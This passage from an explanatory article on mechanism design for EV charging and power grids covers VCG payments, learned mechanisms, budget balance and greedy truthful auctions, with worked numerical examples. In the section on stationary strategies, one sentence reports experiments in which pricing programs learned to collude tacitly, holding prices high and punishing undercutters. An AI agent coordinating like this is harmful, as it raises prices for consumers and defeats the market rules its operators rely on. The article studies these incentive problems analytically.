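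With posted prices, a user's incentive to be honest doesn't depend on how well the program is trained. A user who gets one offer at a fixed price does best by buying whatever is worth most to them after payment. Poor training leads to bad prices and lower total value, but it doesn't give the user a reason to buy anything else. The guarantee is weaker at a charging site, where a driver could turn down the first offer and wait for a cheaper one. Posted prices also can't always achieve the efficient allocation, because the operator has to set them before it knows what the charge is worth to the driver.

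### When today's reports feed tomorrow's forecast

So far we have assumed that the operator has a correct simulator. If it has to learn the probabilities from users' reports, users have a new reason to lie, because their reports affect the operator's forecast as well as today's allocation.

Suppose C's driver is a regular who needs a charge on half of all days, and the operator estimates this probability from the share of past days on which she reported. She reported on 5 of the past 10 days, so the operator charges B first, and C's driver pays 6 whenever she displaces A. If the estimate rose above 2/3, the operator would charge A first, and C's driver would have hour 2 to herself for free.

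So she starts reporting a value of 10 every day. After six days the operator has recorded 11 reports in 16 days, or 69%, and switches to charging A first. About three of those six reports were false, and each cost her 6 for a charge she didn't need, 18 in total. After the switch she saves 6 each day she needs a charge, an average of 3 a day, so she recovers her losses within another six days. Further false reports are free because nobody else wants hour 2. B's driver no longer gets a charge, and the expected total falls from 12 to 11 a day.

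This driver has no reason to lie if only a single day counts, and she profits from lying only because she comes back. A driver who visits once is unaffected by tomorrow's forecast, so the problem is worst at sites with regular customers, which are otherwise the best places to use a forecast. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes the same danger. A user who reports after every round has many more chances to manipulate the outcome than one who bids once, and may accept early losses for later gains.

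An operator could avoid this by learning from old records and then keeping the forecast fixed. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) gives a method for learning a dynamic VCG mechanism from a fixed set of data. New reports then can't change what the operator has learned. But the old records must be truthful, and the forecast becomes less accurate as the customers change.

### Why prices are harder to learn than decisions

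Researchers judge a learning method by its regret, which is the total value lost over T rounds compared with an operator who knew the probabilities from the start. A good method's regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. In many standard problems, the best achievable regret grows in proportion to √T. When the operator also has to learn VCG payments, the usual rate is T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, this raises regret from 32 to 100 after 1,000 rounds, and from 1,000 to 10,000 after a million.

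VCG payments are hard to learn because they depend on policies that the operator never carries out. To find A's payment, the operator has to know how well the others would do under the best policy for a site without A. An ordinary learning program mostly tries decisions that look good for everyone together, including A. It may never try the decisions that would be best without A, so the operator may never learn their value.

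In *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022) have the operator explore first when the probabilities are unknown. The process runs in episodes that all start from the same state, like days at a site that empties overnight. For the first T^(2/3) of T episodes, the operator ignores value and chooses the decisions it knows least about. It then uses the data to plan the policy and estimate each user's payment. Over 1,000 days, exploration would take about 100 days.

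Total value, the users' utility and the operator's utility all have a regret of order T^(2/3). The operator can keep updating its estimates after the exploration phase, which reduces part of the regret to order √T, but the regret from exploration remains. Lyu and colleagues prove that no method can do better than T^(2/3) for all three quantities at once. Kandasamy and colleagues had found the same limit in a simpler setting without changing states. The limit applies even if every user is honest, so this part of the regret comes from the need to work out the right payments.

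Both groups guarantee honesty only in the long run. In the mechanism of Kandasamy and colleagues, a user's total gain from lying over T rounds is at most of order T^(2/3), so the average gain per round tends to zero. Of their two versions, the one that separates exploration from use limits gains from lying more tightly, while the one that learns continuously gives honest users a stronger guarantee against losing money overall.

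### A site that never resets

*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a process that continues indefinitely. In each round, the operator observes the state, chooses an allocation and charges each user. The users then learn what the allocation was worth to them and report it, honestly or not, and the process moves to a new state. The same n users take part throughout, so the model suits a depot shared by several bus companies better than a public charging site.

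If the operator knew the whole MDP and the users submitted their values in advance, it would choose the policy π* with the highest average value per round and charge

pᵢ = J(π₋ᵢ*; R₋ᵢ) − J(π*; R₋ᵢ)

R₋ᵢ is the combined value of everyone except user *i*, J is its average per round under the given policy, and π₋ᵢ* is the best policy for the others alone. This is again the VCG payment. Leon and Etesami prove that honesty is then best for each user, whatever the others do. Parkes and Singh could not guarantee this because some of their users had yet to report. Here all users report before the operator chooses a policy, so no user has to predict another's report.

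The learning algorithm starts without knowing the probabilities or the values. It works in episodes of increasing length, but the state carries over from one episode to the next:

1. The operator puts a new policy into effect and charges nobody for a short time, while the site settles into its new pattern.
2. It keeps the same policy for a longer period, charges each user a fixed payment per round and collects reports. The policy includes enough random choice for every decision to occur in every state at least a fraction δ of the time.
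3. It uses all the data so far to estimate the transition probabilities and each user's values, with a margin of error for each.
4. It calculates the next policy from the high end of the value estimates, then solves one further problem per user to find the payments.

To calculate a user's payment, the operator uses a high estimate of what the others could get without that user and a low estimate of what they get with the user there, so it tends to charge slightly too much. Leon and Etesami also give a version that reverses the estimates and tends to charge too little.

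With high probability, the regret in total value is at most of order

εTn + α^(−4/3) δ^(−1/3) S^(−1/2) T^(2/3) n

apart from logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and ε is the loss per round from continued random exploration, which doesn't go away however long the process runs. An operator that knows T in advance can choose a small ε, and Leon and Etesami conclude that the regret can then match the T^(2/3) of the earlier work. But a smaller ε generally requires a smaller δ, which makes the second term larger, so the regret should grow somewhat faster than that.

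The remaining symbol, α, comes from the strong assumption that, after any decision in any state, the process has a probability of at least α of moving to each of the other states in a single step. A charging site doesn't satisfy this assumption. A car that needs ten hours of charging can't need only one an hour later, and if the state includes the time of day, three o'clock is always followed by four o'clock.

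The assumption also makes the bound weak for large problems. The S probabilities add up to 1, so α can't be more than 1/S, and δ must be even smaller. With 1,000 states, the regret bound falls below the total value at stake only after more than 30 billion rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm may do much better than this worst-case bound, though this isn't proven. Lyu and colleagues avoid a direct dependence on the number of states by assuming that values and probabilities are linear functions of a limited number of known features. An operator would then have to find features for which this is true.

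Leon and Etesami call their learned mechanism approximately truthful because the average gain per round from lying tends to zero or less. They prove that the total gain over T rounds is at most of order T^(2/3). No round can be worth more than 1 to a user, so, again ignoring constants, a user might gain about 22 by lying over 100 rounds, or 22% of the maximum. Over a million rounds the limit is about 10,000, or 1%. The bound therefore gives little protection in the early rounds, when the operator knows least and a lie can influence it most. The lack of a reset makes this worse. Leon and Etesami note that a dishonest user may steer the process into a bad set of states, and that the algorithm may take many rounds to get out.

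This guarantee also requires the other users' strategies to be stationary, meaning that their reports depend only on the current state and allocation, apart from fixed random variation. They may lie, but they can't change how they lie in response to what happens. Lyu and colleagues describe lies similarly, as reports that follow a fixed set of false values. Neither description covers, for example, charging software that changes its reports in response to the site's prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites experiments in which pricing programs in a simulated market learned, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any program that undercut the rest. Software acting for a depot's users might learn to coordinate similarly.

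### The price of exact honesty

Approximate honesty may not be good enough. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, object that a user may tell a big lie for a small gain. If honesty isn't an exact equilibrium, users may also expect others to lie, which can give them more reason to lie themselves. Babaioff et al. accept that an approximate guarantee is enough if users lie only for significant gains. A driver may not bother to lie to save a few cents, but software could easily look for such small gains.

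Babaioff and colleagues therefore ask how much an operator must give up to guarantee exact honesty. They study a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an operator repeatedly chooses one of several options and learns only about the one it chose. Their application is online advertising, but the problem can be restated with chargers. Two delivery fleets compete for one reserved charging slot a day. Each reports once, at the start, how much it values a completed charge. Nobody knows how often each fleet's van will turn up for its slot, and each day the operator learns only about the fleet that has the slot.

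In a simple mechanism, the operator gives the fleets free slots on alternate days for a period fixed in advance. It then gives all later slots to the fleet with the highest product of reported value and measured attendance rate. Suppose the first fleet reports 10 and turned up 60% of the time (a product of 6), and the second reports 8 and turned up 50% of the time (a product of 4). The first fleet wins and pays 4/0.6, or about 6.67, for each completed charge. This is the lowest value it could have reported and still won, so it has no reason to misreport.

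The operator would waste fewer slots if it let the reports influence the trial period and kept learning afterwards. But to calculate the payments, it would then need to know how many charges the winner would have received with a lower report. That depends on whether the other fleet's van would have turned up on days when it had no slot, which the operator can't observe.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that this obstacle is general. They consider mechanisms that make no random choices and in which honesty is optimal whatever the other users report and however the random events turn out. With two users, the operator can't let reports affect the allocation in any round whose outcome influences later rounds. It therefore has to separate exploration from using what it learns, and its regret is at least of order T^(2/3), compared with √T if users are honest anyway. With more than two users, the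 proof also assumes that a change in one user's report can't move a slot from a second user to a third. The difference is even larger when one user is clearly the best choice, because the regret of ordinary learning methods then grows only with the logarithm of T, while that of a truthful mechanism still grows as a power of T.

Randomization removes most of this computation. In *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010), the operator occasionally replaces a user's report with a random lower one and runs its normal allocation rule on the result. The operator can then observe what happens when a user reports less instead of calculating it. The method requires an allocation rule that never gives a user less for a higher report.

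Suppose a driver reports 6 and would get a charge with any report above 4. With probability 99%, the operator leaves her report alone, and she pays the full 6. Otherwise it replaces the report with a random number between 0 and 6. About a third of the time this number is still high enough to get her the charge. She then pays 6 but gets a rebate of 600, because the operator multiplies the rebate by 100 to make up for giving it so rarely. Her average payment is about

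0.99 · 6 − 0.01 · ⅓ · 594 ≈ 4

which is the price she should pay, although the operator never calculated the threshold of 4. Honesty is then optimal on average over the operator's random choices, whatever the other users report and however other chance events turn out. Babaioff and colleagues combine this method with a new allocation rule and bring the regret down to order √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

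This doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) limit found by Kandasamy and colleagues, because users in their setting learn their values only by experience. Their limit also applies to the largest of three losses compared with VCG: in total value, in the users' utility and in the operator's utility. Babaioff and colleagues measure only the loss in total value.

The drawback is that payments vary widely. The driver in the example pays her full reported value almost every time, so she gains nothing from those visits, and about once in 300 visits she receives 594. If the operator changed reports more often, the rebates would be smaller, but more allocations would be wrong. Babaioff and colleagues report that Wilkens and Sivan later proved this trade-off to be the best possible in the worst case.

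In both papers by Babaioff and colleagues, as in the other learning results, the same users are present in every round. None of these results covers users who choose when to report their arrival, as drivers do at a charging site. The approximate guarantee of Parkes and colleagues still applies when arrival times are private, but only if the forecast is already correct.

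## What if users' needs change after they arrive?

Many energy users, unlike those in the examples so far, don't know everything about their own needs when they arrive. A household can't say on Monday how much heating it will want on Thursday, and a driver who plans to stay until five may learn at noon that she has to leave at two. If the operator relies only on the first report, it plans with outdated information, but users can lie in any corrections it accepts too.

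Parkes mentions users who discover their types over time, such as a bidder who must receive a resource before knowing what it is worth, but in his main model users come and go with fixed types. Economists have mostly studied the reverse case, in which the group of users is fixed and each user's type changes at random, partly in response to the operator's decisions. For example, a house that was heated this morning needs less heat this afternoon. *Dynamic Market Design* (2026) describes the task in that case as designing long-term contracts rather than managing a flow of participants.

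### A battery shared over two evenings

Dana and Eli share their building's battery. It holds one unit of energy, which one of them can use either tonight or tomorrow evening. Dana already knows whether her needs are high or low. If they are high, the unit is worth 9 to her tonight and 8 tomorrow, and if they are low, 5 tonight and 4 tomorrow. Both cases are equally likely. Eli has no use for the unit tonight. Tomorrow he will find out whether he has to work from home. The unit is worth 12 to him if he does and 6 if he doesn't, again with equal probability.

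| Dana's needs | Total if Dana uses the unit tonight | Total if held, Eli at home | Total if held, Eli out | Average if held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Low | 5 | 12 | 6 | 9 |

The operator should hold the unit in both cases, then give it to whoever values it more tomorrow. When Dana's needs are high, this depends on a second report from Eli. If he could report only tonight, he could say only that the unit will be worth 9 to him on average. The operator could then achieve an average total of 9, instead of 10.

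### Paying for each period's decision

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, have users report their current type in every period and pay in every period for the effect of that period's decision on the others. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total value from state s onwards, and V₋ᵢ*(s) the highest expected total for the others if user *i* disappeared now. The operator takes the efficient decision *a*, and user *i* pays

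pᵢ(s) = V₋ᵢ*(s) − [ Σ vⱼ(a) + δ · E V₋ᵢ*(s′) ]

The sum covers this period's values for everyone except *i*, and s′ is the next state, which depends on *a*. The discount factor δ makes later value count for less, except in the battery example, where it is 1. The bracket is what the others could get if the operator took this decision and user *i* then left. The payment therefore covers only the harm done in this period, and later payments cover later harm.

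Suppose Dana's needs are high. Without Eli, she would use the unit tonight, a use worth 9 to her. Because the operator holds it until tomorrow, she can get at most 8, so Eli pays the difference of 1 tonight. Dana pays nothing tonight, since the operator would have held the unit for Eli even without her. Tomorrow, if Eli works from home, he gets the unit and pays 8, its value to Dana. If he doesn't, Dana gets it and pays 6.

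On average, Eli's utility is −1 + ½ · (12 − 8) = 1 and Dana's is ½ · (8 − 6) = 1. These are again the amounts they add to the expected total, which would be 9 without either of them. The online VCG mechanism gives users the same average utility, but sets it through a discount on arrival, when the operator would have only their first report.

To see why honesty pays, suppose that user *i*'s report leads to decision *a* and that the user is honest afterwards. From the next period on, the user expects to gain V*(s′) − V₋ᵢ*(s′). Adding this period's value and subtracting the payment gives

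[ Σ vⱼ(a) + δ · E V*(s′) ] − V₋ᵢ*(s)

where the sum now includes user *i*. As with the earlier VCG payments, the user therefore wants the highest expected total, and no single lie can help. It follows from a standard result in dynamic programming that no series of lies can either. If Dana claims that the unit is worth 11 to her tonight, for instance, the operator lets her use it and charges her 9, the average value Eli loses. The unit is worth 9 to her, so she gains nothing, when honesty would have given her an average of 1.

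Bergemann and Välimäki call the resulting guarantee periodic ex post incentive compatibility. After every history, reporting honestly is each user's best choice whatever the others' current types, as long as the others are honest too. This matches the within-period guarantee of Cavallo and colleagues. Users may still regret an honest report once they learn more.

The participation guarantee works similarly. At the start of every period, an honest user expects to do at least as well by staying in the mechanism as by leaving it for good. The user can still lose overall. If Eli turns out not to work from home, he has paid 1 and received nothing, but he was willing to pay it at the time and owes nothing more.

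If the operator collected the payment of 1 tomorrow instead, Eli's incentives would be the same as long as he couldn't leave. If he could, he would rather leave than pay after learning that he didn't need the unit. Bergemann and Välimäki define a condition called efficient exit, under which users neither pay nor receive anything once they can no longer affect the allocation. They prove that the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that satisfies this condition along with their honesty and participation guarantees, provided that the set of possible types is rich enough to include, for example, a user who wants one particular decision now and nothing afterwards.

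No payment is negative in the model, because the other users can't do better than their own best plan. This assumes that every decision is still possible without the user, which isn't true when the user is a household that supplies energy.

### Prices for delay and for learning

Payments can be much lower than in a one-off auction when a user only delays the others. In a scheduling example, Bergemann and Välimäki consider users who each need a facility once and can wait indefinitely. Suppose three drivers value a charge at 100, 80 and 60, the site can charge one car an hour, and an hour's delay reduces the value of a charge by 10%. Without the first driver, the other two would get a total value of 80 + 0.9 · 60 = 134. With her, they each wait an hour longer and the total falls to 120.6, so she pays the difference, 13.4. In a one-off Vickrey auction she would pay 80.

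Payments can also exceed any rival's expected value if users learn what something is worth by using it. Suppose three taxi firms want the same charging bay, which the operator assigns for a day at a time. Firm A is the efficient choice today. The bay is worth 5 a day to firm B. It is worth either 10 or 0 a day to firm C, with equal probability, and one day's use would reveal which. With δ = 0.9, giving the bay to B forever is worth 50. Trying C first is worth 100 if C's value is 10, and 0.9 · 50 = 45 if it is 0, because B takes over the next day, so the average is 72.5.

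Bergemann and Välimäki show that in this setting the winner pays (1 − δ) times the value the others could achieve together. Firm A therefore pays 7.25 a day, although neither rival expects the bay to be worth more than 5. The difference is the value of being able to try C and switch back. With only one rival, there is no one to switch to, so the winner pays that rival's current expected value.

An operator that wants efficiency doesn't need to commit to future decisions, because a plan that is efficient today remains efficient tomorrow. An operator that wants the most revenue generally does need to commit, because it deliberately distorts some decisions away from efficiency to charge more. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Pavan, Segal and Toikka showed that these distortions shrink as a user's initial information becomes less relevant. For example, if half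 of any difference in a household's needs carries over from one day to the next, the distortion halves each day and is an eighth of its initial size after three days.

### Balancing the budget

When Dana's needs are high, the shared battery's operator collects an average of 8 from Dana and Eli, while they keep only 1 each. If they own the battery together, they would rather keep all the money between them. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) shows how to do this without losing efficiency. In a 2007 draft, Athey and Segal suggested scheduling power plants with private start-up and shut-down costs as one application.

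They begin with a "team mechanism", which ignores the budget. In every period, the operator pays each user the total value that the others receive. Each user's utility then equals the total value to all users, so each user does best by being honest if the others are honest. The cost is very high, because with n users the operator pays out n − 1 times the total value. For Dana and Eli, the operator would pay an average of 10 to distribute energy worth 10.

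A well-known way to balance the budget in a one-off decision is to pay each user the *expected* value that their report leaves for the others, and have the others fund the payment. The amount depends only on the user's own report, so the others can't influence what they pay. Athey and Segal show why this fails when users report at different times.

Suppose Dana funds such a payment to Eli. If he reports 12, he always gets the unit and Dana gets nothing, so his payment is 0. If he reports 6, Dana gets the unit only when her needs are high, an average value of ½ · 8 = 4, so he receives 4. If he didn't know Dana's needs, he would be honest. But by the second evening she has reported them:

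- If her needs are high and Eli's value is 6, honesty gives him 4. By reporting 12, he gets the unit and a utility of 6, while the total falls from 8 to 6.
- If her needs are low and Eli's value is 12, honesty gives him 12. By reporting 6, he still gets the unit and also receives 4.

The operator could instead base Eli's payment on Dana's actual report, paying him 8 when she gets the unit and 0 otherwise. Eli would then be honest, but Dana would not be, because she funds the payment. If her needs are high and she reports them honestly, she gets an average of 4 from the battery and 6 for the value she leaves to Eli, but pays him 4, which leaves her with 6. If she reports low needs, she never gets the unit, but she receives 9 and pays nothing. Lying gains her 3, and the expected total falls from 10 to 9.

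Athey and Segal's solution is to pay each user for the *change* that their latest report makes to the others' expected value. When Dana's needs are high, she expects an average of 4 from the battery before Eli reports. If he then reports 6, she gets the unit, worth 8, so her expected value rises by 4 and she pays him 4. If he reports 12, her expected value falls by 4 and he pays her 4. These payments average zero as long as Eli is honest. If her needs are low, Eli's report makes no difference to her and neither pays. Dana therefore expects to pay Eli nothing on average, whatever she reports, so she has no reason to misreport to lower her payments.

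Dana's report changes Eli's expected value in the same way. Before she reports, he expects 7.5 from the battery. If she reports high needs, this falls to 6, so she pays him 1.5. If she reports low needs, it rises to 9, so he pays her 1.5. When her needs are high and she reports them honestly, she gets an average of 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If she reports low needs instead, she gets only Eli's payment of 1.5. She loses 1 by lying, which again equals the fall in the expected total.

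All three mechanisms make the same decisions but divide the value differently. When Dana's needs are high, the averages are:

| Mechanism | Dana | Eli | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pivot | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Team | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Balanced | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The balanced mechanism has a weaker honesty guarantee. Athey and Segal prove only that it is Bayesian incentive compatible, and this guarantee depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose Dana knows that Eli works from home with probability 0.8, but the payments still assume one half. If her needs are low, honesty gives her 1.5. If she instead reports high needs, she pays 1.5 at first, but with probability 0.8 she receives 4 the next evening. Otherwise she pays 4 for a unit worth 4 to her. Lying gives her 0.8 · 4 − 1.5 = 1.7 on average, which is more than she gets from honesty. Under the team mechanism she wouldn't gain by lying,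 because the lie would lower the true expected total.

Balancing the budget also requires each user's private information to be independent of other users', except for any influence through the operator's decisions. Athey and Segal allow for publicly observed signals, so the operator can again handle a common cause, such as cold weather, by adding it to the state.

Users may also refuse to take part. If Dana owned the battery, she could stay out and use the unit tonight, which is worth 9 to her when her needs are high. The mechanism gives her only 2.5 in that case. A fixed payment of 6.5 from Eli would fix this here. Dana would get 9 with high needs and 8 with low ones, and Eli would still gain 1 on average. But Athey and Segal point out that in some well-known one-off settings, no efficient mechanism with a balanced budget can persuade everyone to take part. They find conditions under which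 participation is possible in every period if users interact indefinitely and are patient enough. Roughly, a user's current information must be of little use for predicting the distant future. This is more plausible for a household's daily heating needs than for the efficiency of its boiler.

### Arrivals, changing needs and lost connections

A real charging site has both complications, because drivers come and go and may change their plans while they are there. Bergemann and Välimäki can represent an absent user as someone in an "inactive" state, who gets no value from anything and privately learns when this changes. This works for a depot with a known list of vehicles but is awkward for a public site, where the operator would need a separate model of everyone who might come.

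Cavallo, Parkes and Singh combine the two models more directly. New users arrive at random, and those already present report changes in their types. As in the dynamic pivot mechanism, each user pays for their effect on the others, which here includes the expected effect on users who have yet to arrive. The honesty guarantee is also the same, and it requires independent arrivals, as the guarantee for online VCG payments does.

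They also allow for users being temporarily unable to report, as when a car's data connection fails while it is still charging. The user's type may keep changing in the meantime. The operator therefore plans using the user's last report and the probabilities of what has happened since, and settles payments when the user is back in contact.

Suppose Eli's connection fails on the second evening and Dana's needs are high. The operator knows only that the unit is worth 9 to Eli on average, which is more than Dana's 8, so it sends the unit to Eli. The expected total is 9 instead of 10, because the operator can't tell when Dana should have the unit.

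Eli also wouldn't gain by disconnecting on purpose. If he doesn't work from home and pretends to be offline, he gets a unit worth 6 to him and later owes 8. More generally, the operator could always have ignored his report, so withholding it can't raise the expected total. But this holds only if he pays when he reconnects. If he could stay offline and never pay, he would gain 6, so the operator needs a deposit or a contract.

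### Balancing supply and demand on a power grid

In *Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ma and Kumar (2019) apply a dynamic VCG mechanism to a power grid, where production has to equal consumption at every moment. They ask whether a participant can do best by being honest even if the others lie.

The payments described so far can't guarantee this. Suppose a household falsely reports on Monday that its home is freezing, then reports the true, comfortable temperature on Tuesday. The operator's plan on Monday assumed the home would still be cold on Tuesday. A neighbor who foresees the reversal may gain by telling a lie that corrects the plan. Ma and Kumar conjecture that no efficient mechanism can prevent this in general, but they find one that does in an important special case.

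In this case, the state of each producer or consumer changes according to

xᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢxᵢ(t) + bᵢuᵢ(t) + wᵢ(t)

For a household, xᵢ could be the difference between the actual and the desired room temperature. The household uses energy uᵢ, which is negative for a producer, and wᵢ is a normally distributed random shock. Its value in each period is qᵢxᵢ² + rᵢuᵢ², where qᵢ is zero or negative and rᵢ is negative. Value therefore falls faster and faster as uᵢ moves away from zero, and as xᵢ does if qᵢ is negative. Control engineers call this a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) system, and the same form can describe a wind turbine. The operator knows a, b, q and r for everyone but can't see the states.

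Ma and Kumar's mechanism separates the effects of shocks that occur at different times:

1. In each period, participants report only their latest shock, such as a room cooling by one degree more than expected.
2. The operator calculates how everyone's energy use should change from now on in response, as if no more shocks were coming, and adds these changes to the existing plan.
3. It charges each participant a VCG payment for this adjustment alone.

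The separation works because the best response to a shock in an LQG system is the shock multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the current state. Future shocks average zero, so the responses to them also average zero, whatever anyone reports today. Today's report therefore can't change the gains or payments a participant expects from later shocks.

Ma and Kumar prove that honesty is then the unique dominant strategy, assuming that everyone will act rationally, and hence honestly, in later periods. They work backwards from the last period and make this assumption at each step. Honesty is best whatever the others report in the current period, which is more than the dynamic pivot mechanism guarantees, but the proof doesn't cover a participant who expects others to make irrational reports later.

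The model suits small adjustments to heating or generation better than car charging, because it has no limits on power or storage and can't represent a driver who needs a full charge or nothing. The shocks must also be independent across participants, so the operator would have to remove the effect of the weather first. If the shocks aren't normally distributed, the mechanism achieves the best total value only among rules that respond to shocks in proportion to their size.

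VCG payments would also leave the operator with a deficit, because its participants include suppliers. Ma and Kumar therefore multiply one part of every payment, the total that the others could achieve without the participant, by a constant c. This doesn't affect honesty as long as c doesn't depend on the reports. If c is too low, the operator still loses money, and if it is too high, some participants leave. Writing Hᵢ for the others' total without participant *i*, they show that a suitable c exists for N participants if

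(N − 1) · H_max ≤ Σ Hᵢ

and all the totals involved are positive. H_max is the largest of the Hᵢ, so it belongs to the participant whom the others would miss least. Loosely, the condition requires that no participant is negligible compared with the rest.

In a one-period example with two producers and two consumers, any c between 1.13 and 1.19 works. With c = 1.18, every payment is within 6% of what the participant would pay or receive at the ordinary competitive price. But if the second producer's marginal cost at zero output rises from 1.2 to 2, no value of c works. As the number of participants grows, c approaches 1 and the payments approach the competitive ones, as long as the condition still holds. Ma and Kumar use this to argue for companies that bundle many small households into one participant.

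It is less clear that scaling helps in the LQG model itself, because every term in a participant's value is a penalty, so the total can't be positive. For the condition to hold, the operator would have to add a benefit from using energy, as the one-period example does.

The operator also has to know the participants' parameters, and asking for them can undermine honesty. In a four-period example with four participants, the first participant has an expected utility of 0.629 if the operator knows the parameters and everyone is honest. If participants report their own parameters at the start, the first can raise its expected utility to 0.631 by exaggerating its q from −1 to −1.3 and then reporting no shocks. The gain is only 0.3%, but it shows that honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

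Ma and Kumar suggest learning the parameters from the day-ahead market, where participants commit to a schedule before any shocks occur. VCG payments would make honesty a dominant strategy if that market stood alone, but a participant who knows that the operator will reuse the parameters the next day may accept a small loss in the first market to gain more in the second. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) studies incentives across day-ahead and real-time markets when some participants are prosumers, who both produce and consume energy. It proposes payments based on scoring rules, formulas that reward accurate forecasts.

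## How much can an operator guarantee without any forecast?

Most of the mechanisms described so far need probabilities that the operator and the users agree on. A new site has no such probabilities, and drivers at an older site may not trust the operator's. A mechanism that uses no forecast gives up the highest expected total, but it can make honesty a dominant strategy, so drivers don't need to consider who else will come or whether others are lying.

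The clearest results are for the simple case where each driver wants one unit of energy at any time during her stay, so her type is again (a, d, v) for arrival, departure and value. The site can deliver one unit an hour, and a unit that nobody takes is wasted.

### Monotonic policies and critical values

A policy is monotonic if a driver who gets a charge would still get one after reporting a higher value, an earlier arrival or a later departure, with the other reports unchanged. A driver's critical value c(a, d) is the lowest value she could report with the stay [a, d] and still get a charge, or infinity if no value would be enough. It depends on the other drivers' reports but not on the value she reports.

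Under a monotonic policy, a shorter stay never has a lower critical value. Any value that wins with the short stay also wins with the long one, so

c(a′, d′) ≥ c(a, d) whenever a ≤ a′ ≤ d′ ≤ d

In *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods*, Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues used this to design truthful payments. Each driver who gets a charge pays the critical value for the stay she reported, and nobody else pays anything. Honesty is then a dominant strategy if drivers can't claim to arrive earlier or leave later than they really do. The proof, which Parkes also gives, compares an honest report with any possible lie:

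1. An honest driver gets a charge when v is above c(a, d), and pays c(a, d). Her utility is v − c(a, d) if this is positive and zero otherwise.
2. A lie about timing can only shorten the stay. If she still gets a charge, she pays c(a′, d′), which is at least c(a, d), so she gains nothing.
3. A lie about value doesn't change the price. It can only make her miss a charge that is worth its price or buy one that isn't.

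The comparison holds for any reports by the others, provided they can't see hers and react to it.

Monotonicity is also necessary if the policy makes no random choices, drivers take part voluntarily and those who get no charge receive no money. Suppose a driver would gain from the charge she gets by reporting a short stay, but would get nothing by reporting a longer one. If she can stay longer, she will claim that she can't. Parkes shows why the condition about money matters with an example in which the operator sells a charge to a driver of type (1, 1, 10) for 8, but gives a driver of type (1, 2, 10) no charge and pays her 100. This policy isn't monotonic, but neither driver can gain by lying.

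A mechanism that makes random choices can also be truthful when a longer reported stay lowers a driver's chance of a charge. Hajiaghayi and colleagues stated that this chance must never fall when she reports a higher value and a longer stay, but a later example by Parkes contradicts this. An impatient driver with a value of 10 always gets a charge and pays 9, so her utility is 1. A patient driver with the same value gets a charge only half the time but pays 2.5 on average, so her utility is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and she has no reason to pretend to be impatient. The correct condition compares the average utility that each reported stay offers, instead of the chance of a charge.

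The optimal policy for the A-B-C site is not monotonic. It makes A wait, so A does not get to charge if C arrives, although A would have if it had claimed to leave after hour 1. Critical-value payments therefore cannot make the policy truthful in dominant strategies.

### The greedy rule

The greedy rule gives each hour of charging to the waiting car with the highest reported value. To find a driver's price, the operator reruns the rule without her and takes the lowest winning value during her stay, counting an empty hour as zero. If she reports a value above that price, she wins one of those hours. The rule is monotonic because a longer stay adds hours to the comparison, which can lower the price but never raise it.

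With Alice (1, 2, 100), Bob (1, 2, 80) and Carol (2, 2, 60), Alice charges in hour 1 and Bob in hour 2. Without Alice, Bob would win hour 1 with 80 and Carol hour 2 with 60, so Alice pays 60. Bob also pays 60. The lies that helped Alice when the operator held a Vickrey auction every hour no longer gain her anything:

| Alice's report | Her charge | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 100), honest | Hour 1 | 60 | 40 |
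| (1, 2, 61), low value | Hour 2 | 60 | 40 |
| (2, 2, 100), an hour late | Hour 2 | 60 | 40 |
| (1, 1, 100), early departure | Hour 1 | 80 | 20 |
| (1, 2, 50), very low value | None | – | 0 |

If everyone is honest, the greedy rule always achieves at least half of the total value possible with perfect hindsight. To prove this, Hajiaghayi and colleagues match every driver who charges in the best hindsight schedule with a driver who charges under the greedy rule:

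- If the greedy rule also charges her, match her with herself.
- If not, look at the hour in which the hindsight schedule charges her. She was present and still waiting then, so the greedy rule must have given that hour to someone with at least as high a value. Match her with that driver.

Each driver in the greedy schedule is matched at most twice, once with herself and once with the driver who has her hour in the hindsight schedule. Neither match has a value higher than hers, so the hindsight total is at most twice the greedy total. The rule therefore has a competitive ratio of 2.

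The greedy rule's total value can fall to just over half of the best possible total. Suppose a driver who can stay for two hours values a charge at 101, and another who must leave after hour 1 values it at 100. The greedy rule charges the first driver in hour 1 and leaves hour 2 empty, for a total of 101 out of a possible 201.

The same guarantee holds for a site with k chargers that serves the k highest values each hour. *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing* (2009) derives it from a more general result. If the value an operator gets each hour is within a factor α of the best use of that hour, the total is within a factor α + 1 of the hindsight optimum. Serving the k highest values is the best use of each hour, so α is 1 and the total is within a factor of 2.

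Hajiaghayi and colleagues also consider cars that can arrive at any moment and need an uninterrupted hour of charging. The operator must sometimes cut off one car to serve a more valuable one. Their rule multiplies a car's value by 2^δ after it has charged for a fraction δ of an hour, so the longer a car has been charging, the higher a newcomer's value must be to displace it. This rule is also truthful, but it guarantees only a fifth of the hindsight total.

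### Why no truthful rule guarantees more than half

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful rule has a ratio better than 2, even if drivers can't overstate their stay. The proof assumes that participation is voluntary and that drivers who don't get a charge aren't paid. We can restate it with two drivers, Fay and Gus, who are both there for hours 1 and 2. Fay values a charge at 101 and Gus values it at 100.

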